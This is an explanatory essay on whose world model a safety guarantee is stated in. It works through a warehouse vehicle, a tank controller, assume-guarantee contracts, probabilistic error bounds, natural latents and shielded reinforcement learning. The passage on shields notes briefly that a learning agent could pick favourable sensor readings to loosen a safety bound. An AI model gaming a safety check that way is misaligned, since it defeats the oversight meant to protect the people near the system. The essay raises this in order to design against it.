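# Whose world model a safety guarantee is stated in, and why it matters

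## What a safety guarantee says and who reads it

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will stay within stated limits, together with a reason to believe it: a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a reasoned argument. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet exceptionally strict safety certification, and some researchers want AI systems to face standards at least as strict. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, list what such a guarantee would have to contain. There is the system, meaning the AI and the hardware and software around it. There is a world model, which describes what can happen in the world, and how likely it is, given what the system does. A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. And a verifier, such as a proof checker or a program that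 searches every reachable state, establishes that the system meets the specification. Put together, a guarantee has the form

*in model M, system S satisfies specification P.*

People tend to state a safety guarantee without naming the world model it depends on. "The vehicle never hits anyone" sounds like a statement about the vehicle alone, but it also depends on a description of the place where the vehicle drives. There are usually several such descriptions, because the developer, the user who buys the system and the regulator who approves it each have one, and many AI systems contain one of their own. The same guarantee can be true in one of these models and false in another, so anyone who relies on it needs to know whose model it refers to.

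### A vehicle that stops in four metres

Take a driverless vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse at 4 m/s, roughly a jogger's pace. Its scanner and software need 0.5 s to register a person and apply the brakes, and on a dry floor the brakes then slow it at 4 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 × 4 + 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 + 2 = 4 m.

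The developer proves from this that the vehicle never hits a stationary person who first appears at least 4 m ahead, where "hits" means reaching the person while still moving. The proof is short and correct.

It uses three numbers. The software sets the speed, and the developer can time the reaction on a bench, but the braking rate depends partly on the floor, which the developer does not own. Makers of warehouse robots state this dependence in their data sheets. For one of its mobile robots, Omron lists the floor requirement "No water, no oil, no dirt" and a minimum coefficient of friction of 0.6. On a level floor, a wheeled vehicle cannot brake harder than that coefficient multiplied by gravity, so 0.6 allows up to about 5.9 m/s². The vehicle in the example needs a coefficient of about 0.41 to reach its 4 m/s². A floor with a coefficient of 0.2 would limit it to about 2 m/s².

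### Why the world model cannot be left out

The developer could prove a claim about the vehicle alone, without assuming anything about the floor. For example, "Whenever the scanner reports an object within 4 m, the software commands full braking within 0.5 s" follows from the code and the processor. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. A collision is an outcome, and whether the braking command prevents it depends on the brakes, tyres and concrete. The developer could instead require the specification to hold in every possible world, but some of those worlds have frictionless floors on which a moving vehicle couldn't brake, so only a vehicle that never moves would meet the requirement.

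Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is supposed to achieve, met this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Its standard formula comes from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in January 1997. Of the environment's place in requirements, Zave later wrote that "it is the only thing". The formula is

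K, S ⊢ R.

K is domain knowledge, a set of statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. S specifies what the machine does at its interface with the environment, and R is the requirement, the condition in the world that the customer wants. The symbol ⊢ means "entails". In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) requires R to follow from K and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Zave and Jackson's R corresponds to the safety specification P in the form given earlier, their S describes the behaviour of the system, and their K corresponds to the world model M.

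Jackson's own example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor, so everything in between has to come from K. One statement in K is that the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Another is that the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor cuts out. A machine that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car coasts 10 inches instead, it will stop an inch and three quarters above the floor, leaving a ledge for passengers to step over, even though the program and the deduction haven't changed.

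The formula involves two quite different standards of evidence. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the conditions under which Zave and Jackson regard the job as done. They require a proof of the entailment, but the domain knowledge need only have been "validated (checked informally) as true of the environment". They also require a proof that K and S are consistent with each other because, as Jureta explains, anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. If a world model included both that the whole warehouse is dry and that aisle 7 is wet, one could use it to prove that the vehicle is safe at any speed.

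This division of labour has continued now that AI systems write proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a machine-checked correctness proof, made with AI agents, for xv6, a small operating system kernel. The theorem depends on a formal model of the processor and a second model of how memory, devices and power failures behave. The team ran conformance tests on the second model and states that these do not prove conformance in all cases. They also found and fixed a bug in the processor model, which other people had written.

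Informal checking can also fail in a way that no amount of care inside the model will reveal. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, examined the card-payment software for the till in his own restaurant. A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, found the core protocol correct relative to a hand-built model, but also found gaps in how the software handled failures. He then tested the code against an emulator of the payment company's service, and afterwards sent a single probe to the company's real test environment. The replies had a different structure from the one the code expected, and a sequence of recovery steps could never run against the live service. The emulator contained the same misreading as the code, so testing one against the other could not reveal the problem.

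### The same floor in four models

Now suppose a pipe leaks in one aisle. On the wet floor the brakes manage only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes

0.5 × 4 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 2 + 4 = 6 m.

A worker steps out 4 m ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle travels 2 m before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 2 m, and reaches the worker at √(4² − 2 × 2 × 2) ≈ 2.8 m/s. The developer's theorem is still true because its model M assumes a dry floor. The proof gives the dry-floor deceleration (a = 4), but a reader has to know to look for it.

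The warehouse manager, who is the user here, does not check the assumptions behind the claim "never hits people". Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) observes that most proved properties have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true", and the manager heard only X in the sales meeting. The manager's world model is in some ways richer than the developer's, since it includes leaking pipes and the habits of the night shift. But it does not include a braking rate, so the manager does not connect the puddle to the guarantee and leaves the aisle open.

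The regulator's inspector drives the vehicle on a standard dry surface, sees it stop within 4 m, and approves it for warehouses. The vehicle and the test floor are real, but the inspector still needs a world model in which other floors are like the test floor to infer how the vehicle will behave on them. Standards fix test conditions in advance so that results are comparable. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers both safety requirements and how to verify them, according to ISO (2023), and TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, notes that it specifies "normal" climatic conditions. Road experience has the same limit. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record supports a low failure rate only in the same operating conditions, and the car itself may change those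 conditions if other drivers grow used to it and start to drive more aggressively around it.

The fourth model is in the vehicle. Its software estimates the floor's grip and updates the estimate from wheel slip each time the vehicle brakes. The last dozen stops were on dry concrete, so the estimate is "dry" when the vehicle turns into the wet aisle. This is the only one of the four models that the vehicle acts on directly. If the estimate had been "wet", the software could have slowed the vehicle to 3.1 m/s. At that speed, 4 m is just enough to stop in, even at the lower braking rate (1.6 m of reaction and 2.4 m of braking).

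So the proof contains no error, but the manager and the regulator are wrong about the aisle, and the vehicle's software represents it incorrectly. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a close parallel from aviation, an accident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. He suggests that the accident may have come from an assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That assumption fails when a plane aquaplanes, because the plane moves without its wheels turning.

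### Differences in facts, scope and vocabulary

The mismatch between wet and dry braking is a difference in facts. Both models have a braking rate, but its value is 2 in one and 4 in the other. This is the easiest kind of mismatch to deal with, because somebody can measure the braking rate in the aisle.

Models also differ in scope, meaning which situations they include. The developer's model has one person in it, who stands still and first appears at least 4 m away. If that person instead walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, they cover 2.25 m in the 1.5 s the vehicle takes to stop on a dry floor. The safe distance then rises to 6.25 m, slightly more than the wet floor required. Every number in the developer's model is right, but the guarantee does not cover people who walk. Manufacturers publish limits of this sort. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that its mobile robot "cannot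 reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets", both of which are common in warehouses.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, looked for differences in scope. They put an automated braking system with a learned pedestrian detector into a driving simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The system met the requirement to brake for pedestrians under the nominal assumptions, but failed it in some cases with children (who appear small to the camera), with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They distinguish these failures from failures in conditions the system was never meant for, such as extreme fog.

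Software verification has the same problem, which becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. A project called OSS-Verify, from Anthropic and the company Theorem, had AI agents prove that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that such a test program usually calls the library in one fixed order, so the theorem covers only one way of using it. Their example is a small library that opens a stream, reads from it and closes it. The proof holds for a client that reads once. A client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library's rules allow, runs 16 bytes past the end. If the library is called "verified", its users may assume that the second client is safe too.

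The proofs are still useful within their scope. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on a compression program with a machine-checked proof. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It had found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which was outside the proof's scope because nobody had verified it. It had also found a memory error in the runtime, the underlying software that the proof wrongly assumes is correct.

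The third kind of difference is in vocabulary. Suppose the vehicle stops in time on a dry floor, but the hard braking throws a crate off its top onto the worker's foot. The manager wanted nobody hurt. The developer's model has positions, speeds and distances but no crate, so the developer cannot use it to state that nobody is hurt, let alone prove it. Van Lamsweerde treats this gap as central to requirements work. Stakeholders state requirements about the world in their own vocabulary, while developers write specifications in theirs, about variables the software can read and set. Jackson shows that even ordinary words can become ambiguous between the two vocabularies. In an airline's software, for example, it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight". Computer Things describes proofs that a small text-padding function produces output of the right length. Users wanted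 text that lines up on the screen, which depends on fonts and on how people see, but the theorem had no term for that.

I would expect vocabulary to cause the most stubborn mismatches.

Someone can find a wrong braking rate by measuring the floor, and a missing pedestrian by listing who uses the aisle. No such check reveals a missing word, because every question the model can express still gets a reassuring answer. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model detailed enough to express the specification, but this helps only if the people who write the specification have asked the manager what counts as harm.

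The wording of a guarantee can change which of the three kinds a case falls under. If the developer adds "on dry floors only", the wet aisle becomes a matter of scope rather than a disagreement about facts. That edit is one of three repairs that Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish. The developer can change the system, for instance by capping its speed at 3.1 m/s; change the requirement, by promising safety only for people who appear at least 6 m away; or narrow the domain, by excluding wet floors. All three make the guarantee true again, but only the speed cap helps the worker who steps out at 4 m, unless someone also keeps the vehicle out of the wet aisle.

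Somebody therefore has to argue, usually in a safety case, that the model in the proof fits the place where the system will run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. A proof like the developer's can be part of that evidence, but the claim that the warehouse floor stays dry needs separate evidence.

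## When a guarantee proved in one model holds in another

When a developer proves a guarantee in one model, a reader may want to rely on it in another. The reader could redo the proof in their own model, but usually lacks the code, tools or time. The original proof may be enough, depending on how the two models relate, and in some cases a short calculation can settle whether it is.

### Models that leave nothing out

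For example, a controller reads the level of a 100-litre tank once a minute and shuts the inlet valve if the tank holds 90 litres or more. In the developer's model, liquid flows in at any rate from 0 to 5 litres a minute, and the rate can change from one minute to the next. The tank provably never overflows in this model, because if the controller leaves the valve open, the tank held less than 90 litres at that reading and will hold less than 95 at the next.

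The plant manager has a different model. After years of logging the pump, the manager believes it delivers between 2 and 4 litres a minute, depending on the temperature. The manager can still rely on the developer's proof, because every sequence of flows in the manager's model is also possible in the developer's. Any overflow in the manager's model would also occur in the developer's, where the developer has proved that none can.

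The developer's model is a *sound abstraction* of the manager's: a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed one allows, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for this. Let f move the detailed model forward by one step and g move the abstract model forward by one step, and let a relate each detailed state to the abstract states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

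f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. In words, taking a detailed step and then abstracting gives nothing that one couldn't also get by abstracting first and then taking an abstract step. If two runs start in matching states, they can therefore stay matched after one step, after two, and for as long as the system runs. The argument needs one more condition, which is easy to forget: a must relate harmful detailed states only to abstract states that the specification forbids. Then any detailed run that ended in harm would have a matching abstract run that broke the specification. With probabilities, the same reasoning gives an inequality. The worst-case probability of harm in the abstract model is at least as high as in the detailed one, so an upper bound proved in the abstract model is valid in both.

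Claims that something *can* happen don't carry over in this way. In the developer's model, the tank can go from 40 litres to 80 in 8 minutes, at 5 litres a minute. In the manager's model, this takes at least 10 minutes. The 8-minute run is one of the extra behaviours that the developer's abstraction allows and the manager's model doesn't. Some important safety claims have this form, such as the claim that an operator can always bring a system to a safe stop. To prove such a claim for the manager, the developer would need a model that allows only behaviours the manager's model also allows.

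Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate the relevant effects where feasible. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. A wider set will include more readers' own models, but it reduces what the developer can prove. If the developer's model allowed an inflow of 12 litres a minute, a tank with 89 litres could hold 101 a minute later, and the theorem would be false for this controller. If the model does not allow that rate but the manager has fitted a new pump that delivers it, the model no longer covers the plant and the proof is of no use there.

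Over-approximation is also the right policy only for things the system doesn't control. Suppose the developer's controller relies on an emergency drain that is blocked in the manager's plant. The developer's model then contains one more possible move than the manager's, but the guarantee fails because that move belonged to the controller. In *Contract Theories*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015) note that ordinary simulation, the step-by-step matching described above, is adequate for closed systems. Open systems, which take inputs from an environment, need *alternating simulation*. Under this rule, one component can replace another if it accepts every input the original accepts and produces only outputs the original could have produced. For world models, this means that the model used in the proof must allow the environment every move that the reader's model allows it, and must allow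 the system only moves that the reader's model also allows.

### Contracts between a component and its surroundings

Engineers who buy components from other companies write this two-sided rule down as a contract. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, bring many versions of the idea into one theory. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that the component assumes and G is the set that it guarantees. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie in A. A component M implements the contract if

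A ∩ M ⊆ G,

so that whenever the assumption holds, the guarantee does too. A second contract C′ = (A′, G′) *refines* C if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

The contract C′ assumes less than C and guarantees more, so any component M that implements C′ also implements C. This holds because A ∩ M ⊆ A′ ∩ M ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, where A and G are the sets of behaviors that C assumes and guarantees, and A′ and G′ are the corresponding sets for C′.

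If the plant manager needs a controller that keeps the tank below 100 litres at inflows up to 4 litres a minute, a supplier who offers "below 95 litres at inflows up to 5" has refined the manager's contract. A rival who offers "below 93 litres at inflows up to 3" has not, despite the lower level, because the guarantee doesn't cover inflows between 3 and 4. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof assistant Coq to prove that C′ refines C exactly when every component that implements C′ implements C and every environment that is legal for C is legal for C′. The rule remains standard, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses it to divide a specification among the parts of a network.

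Car manufacturing depends on this kind of reasoning, because a company that makes a steering sensor often doesn't know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the future vehicle and develops the part against them. A carmaker that installs the part has to check that the vehicle meets those assumptions, and if it doesn't, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part. A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI system is in much the same position as the sensor maker, since it can't know every product its customers will build.

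The check works only if the supplier has written down the assumptions, and a buyer who orders a new part must be equally explicit about where it will be used. Benveniste and colleagues say that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurring reason work gets sent back across the supply chain. The specification a supplier receives may omit, for example, failure rates or possible sources of interference through shared resources. The monograph also cites a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of automotive tasks in system integration, testing and verification ran late.

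When two components work together, one component's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose the tank controller assumes that the level sensor is accurate to within a litre, and the sensor's maker guarantees that accuracy between 0 and 40 °C. A buyer of both no longer has to assume that the sensor is accurate, but does have to keep it between 0 and 40 °C. The assumption is now about the room's temperature, which the manager can check with a thermometer.

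Combining contracts can also produce a guarantee with no content. Under Kastenbaum and colleagues' definition, a state satisfies a contract if it lies outside the assumption or inside the guarantee. If the assumptions contradict each other, every state lies outside them, so even a controller that leaves the valve open forever satisfies the contract. Zave and Jackson guard against the same problem by requiring a proof that domain knowledge is consistent. Assumptions that are each sensible can still contradict each other. For example, one supplier might assume a sealed cabinet, to keep moisture out, while another assumes a ventilated one, to let heat escape.

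Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *compatible* if at least one legal environment exists, and a reader should check this before considering the guarantee. Compatibility is a weak condition, since the only legal environment might be the supplier's laboratory. The reader still has to show that their own site is legal, which may be impossible to prove. The 2015 slides therefore pair contracts with observers, which are tests that can show that an environment is illegal but not that it is legal.

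### Small errors that add up over time

Often neither model contains the other, and their probabilities differ slightly. A standard measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any single event. If a valve sticks in the next minute with probability 0.00001 in one model and 0.00002 in the other, and the models are otherwise identical, the distance for that minute is 0.00001.

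Suppose the distance is at most ε for the next step, whatever state the system is in and whatever it does. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved that the probability of any event over n steps then differs by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

We can see why by running the two models side by side from the same state. Since their next-step distributions are within ε of each other, we can arrange the random draws so that both models move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε. They stay together for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Until they separate, whatever happens in one happens in the other, so only runs that have separated can contribute to a difference. Bian and Abate's proof is more general because it also covers models whose states are similar but not identical.

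Take ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 10⁴, which for a controller that acts once a second is under three hours. The bound is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.095.

If the developer has proved that the probability of harm over those 10,000 steps is at most 10⁻⁶, the reader can conclude only that it is at most about 0.095 in their own model, with nearly all of that bound coming from the difference between the models. To keep the extra error down to 10⁻⁶, the models would have to agree to within about 10⁻¹⁰ per step. A statistical rule of thumb is that after N trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. Establishing a rate below 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore take 30 billion trials without a failure, or about 950 years at one a second, for just one kind of failure in one state.

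Bian and Abate also show that no tighter bound holds in general. In their example, one system never fails and another fails with probability ε at each step, so their probabilities of having failed within n steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This case arises when a developer leaves a rare failure out of the model.

Many pairs of models are much closer than the error bound guarantees. Bian and Abate built a weather model for a holiday resort, divided its continuous humidity scale into 1,000 cells to simplify it, and calculated the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. The simplified model gave 0.365437, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer was 0.365845, so the real error was about a seventh of the bound. They could know this only because they had the exact answer, and a reader who has only the bound can't assume the real error is that small.

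Watching the system may not reveal which model is correct. Suppose someone picks one of two models by a fair coin toss and shows an observer a single run. If the distance between the models over the whole run is d, the best observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + d/2. For d = 0.095 this is about 0.55, hardly better than chance. Two models can therefore be nearly impossible to tell apart over 10,000 steps even though one is tens of thousands of times more dangerous than the other.

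The definition of "close" matters too. Some earlier work used a weaker condition, which groups states whose neighbours behave similarly and compares only the probability of entering the group. Bian and Abate construct a chain of states in which each behaves almost like the next, but the two ends behave oppositely. One system moves to the first state and the other to the last. Under the weaker condition the two systems count as close, because both are certain to enter the chain, but after two steps one is certain to reach a given outcome and the other is certain not to.

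Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar formula in a footnote, as "a very simple example" of accounting for uncertainty about the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets the specification in that model for n steps, then one should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the numbers above, this is about 0.905, which is 1 minus 0.095. If the developer has not proved that the policy always meets the specification in the model, but only that harm has probability at most δ, the reader's bound on the probability of harm becomes δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

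The formula's effect seems milder in the footnote, where 0.905 is a level of confidence, than beside a proved 10⁻⁶. Both versions require ε to hold at every step, so errors must be small wherever the system goes. A wrong constant doesn't keep errors small everywhere. On the warehouse's wet floor, the developer's model is wrong about every hard stop, so ε there is close to 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. One alternative is to prove the guarantee for a set of probabilities, as researchers do with robust MDPs.

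### Doubt about the argument itself

So far the reader has known how the two models differ. But "the pump never exceeds 5 litres a minute" and "ε is below 10⁻⁵" are themselves conclusions that someone reached by an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on condition that its own argument is sound. Let A now stand for the event that the argument is sound. The probability that the reader wants is

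P(harm) = P(harm | A) P(A) + P(harm | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a developer proves that P(harm | A) is 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument has a serious flaw and a 10⁻² chance of harm if it does. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁵, so the reader's total probability of harm is about ten thousand times the proved figure. Another reader, who knows the site and distrusts one of the assumptions, puts the chance of a flaw at 0.1 and, with the same chance of harm if there is one, gets a total of about 10⁻³. Both readers may accept every line of the proof. A stronger proof would not bring their estimates closer, since cutting the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would change the first reader's total by about 0.01% and the second reader's by even less.

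Ord and colleagues split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Each has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric, which Ord and colleagues count as a calculation error.

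A machine-checked proof raises only P(C). If P(T) is 0.999, P(M | T) is 0.99 and P(C) is 0.999, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.2%. Using a proof checker to raise P(C) to 1 lowers that chance to about 1.1%. These figures are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a system that operates among people and weather, where the model is likely to be the weakest of the three.

P(not A) is hard to estimate in practice. Ord and colleagues start from retractions of biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, the retraction rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would turn the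 Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had just a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument after the accelerator had already run for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk, below 10⁻¹² per year, was reassuring, but it came late and depends on further models that could also be wrong.

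P(harm | not A) is itself a guess, so including it can look like replacing a calculated number with an invented one. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate and that few people would claim to know its value. But taking the 10⁻⁹ at face value also means guessing that the second term is negligible, which is close to the most optimistic guess available. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection for AI, where critics ask what the probabilities could be based on. It argues that risk management often has to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also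 a choice.

A reader can also calculate how low P(harm | not A) would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, without estimating its actual value, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and that destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. P(harm | not A) × P(not A) then has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, P(harm | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. The reader can then ask anyone who wants to proceed to defend that figure. For more ordinary systems, there may be data for estimating P(harm | not A). If the proof about the tank does not apply, the plant has an unverified controller, and accident records for such controllers give a starting point, although the conditions that broke the assumption may also make accidents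 more likely.

If most of the total doubt is about whether the argument is sound, the remedy is another argument that doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed have a 10⁻⁶ chance of both being flawed. The later safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has this structure. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones without causing harm. If that argument also failed, the observed ages of white dwarfs and neutron stars would limit how fast black holes can grow.

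It is hard to make arguments independent when they all use the same world model. A second proof in the developer's model, even with a different proof checker, guards against calculation errors but doesn't change the other factors. A second check adds little when it shares its assumptions with the first, as with Dubray's emulator, which contained the same misreading as the payment code it tested.

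### Translating between vocabularies

All these calculations assume that both models can represent the harm in question. If the developer's model includes only litres and valve positions, and the manager wants nobody to get burned, someone has to express that goal in terms of litres and valve positions.

In research on *causal abstraction*, one causal model is a faithful, coarser version of another if a map from detailed states to coarse ones respects interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a variable. Changing the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the change and then making it in the coarse model. This must hold for every detailed change that the coarse model can describe.

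For example, two equipment cabinets might hold electronics that fail above 50 °C, while a coarse model tracks only the cabinets' average temperature. Setting the average to 40 °C could mean setting both cabinets to 40 °C, in which case nothing fails, or setting one to 20 °C and the other to 60 °C, in which case the hotter one fails. Setting the average therefore has no definite effect on failures, so a limit on it doesn't translate into a claim about them. A limit of 50 °C on the hotter cabinet's temperature translates exactly into "no failures", because that temperature does have a definite effect on them.

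Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a person can be sure of a translation without seeing the other model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree about the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Each latent has to account for everything that connects the observables, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. They prove that Alice can be certain that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if Λ also satisfies *redundancy*:

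Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

That is, one can work out Λ from either observable alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

If Λ can be read off from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it is information that they share. All shared information has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if X₁ alone determines Λ, and the same argument applies to X₂.

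Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Any small region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in two well-separated regions are close to independent. We can therefore expect other good models of the gas to contain temperature in some form. The bias of a die is not a natural latent over two single rolls, because one roll reveals little about it, but it is approximately one over two batches of 500 rolls. The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In a worked example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the redundancy condition fails by 0.058 bits (one fair coin toss is 1 bit), and the theorem limits the uncertainty left after translation to about 0.12 bits.

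Many things that matter for safety are unlike temperature: a hairline crack in one bolt, for example, may leave no trace elsewhere in the plant. The crack then fails the redundancy condition, and a second model could explain every connection between the bolt and the rest of the plant without a term for the crack. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the observables, so it doesn't apply if they disagree about how fast the pump runs. And it covers only prediction, whereas a world model for a safety guarantee has to describe what happens when the system acts. Two models can agree about everything observed so far and still disagree about the effect of opening a valve that nobody has opened.

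A "never" guarantee doesn't need a full translation. The condition on harmful states in a sound abstraction requires only that the developer's description cover every state the manager would call harmful, and it may cover harmless ones too. The developer and the manager could list the ways the liquid might burn someone, such as an overflow, a leaking seal or a splash through an open lid. They could then add the seal and the lid to the model and forbid overflows, leaking seals and open lids. The new specification would also forbid an open lid when nobody is near the tank, which is less convenient but no less safe. The people who work beside the tank would need to judge whether the list is complete.

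## How verified reinforcement learning chooses its model

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for the results. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward.

An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions unless something stops it. Many researchers use a *shield*, a component that blocks any action that could break the specification according to the shield's world model. The agent can be a neural network that nobody has verified, because the proof is about the shield. Where the shield's model comes from determines which assumption a reader has to check before relying on the guarantee. An expert may write one model or several, a program may estimate one from data, or a tool may generate one from a simulator.

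### One model written by an expert

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track, the end of the stretch that the scheduler has cleared for it. The train is at position x with speed v. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, it either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. The shield permits acceleration only if

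x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after a full cycle of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. If the inequality fails, the shield makes the train brake. With A and B both 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, a train at 20 m/s may accelerate only if it has at least 241 m of cleared track ahead, although it could stop in 200 m if it braked at once. The safety proof shows that the train starts with enough room to stop and still has enough after any permitted action. Within those limits, the agent can learn whatever saves time or energy.

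An expert who isn't sure how well the brakes work has to assume the worst, which makes the train slow, so Feng and colleagues let the expert leave some parameters unspecified. In one version, a command to accelerate at u produces θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown, and the shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Suppose these bounds start at 0.7 and 0.1. The guaranteed braking is then only 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 m/s², so the shield reserves 333 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements during the trip tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it reserves only 235 m.

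Measurements are noisy, so tightening a bound might always be a mistake. The expert sets in advance the total probability allowed for such mistakes, called the safety budget, and each update uses some of it. The agent may learn when to use the budget and how to weight the readings, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep the readings that favour a high speed and discard the rest.

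The safety theorem applies to what Feng and colleagues call a *compatible environment*. Each state of the environment must translate to a state of the model, and there must also be a translation for actions. Whenever the shield permits an action, the model must allow every next state that the environment could produce, which is essentially the condition for a sound abstraction. Measurement errors must also follow the distribution that the expert wrote down. In a compatible environment, a run that starts in an acceptable state stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget.

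A sensor with a constant offset violates the condition on measurement errors. Averaging more readings reduces random noise but leaves the offset in place, so the bound gets tighter around a wrong value.

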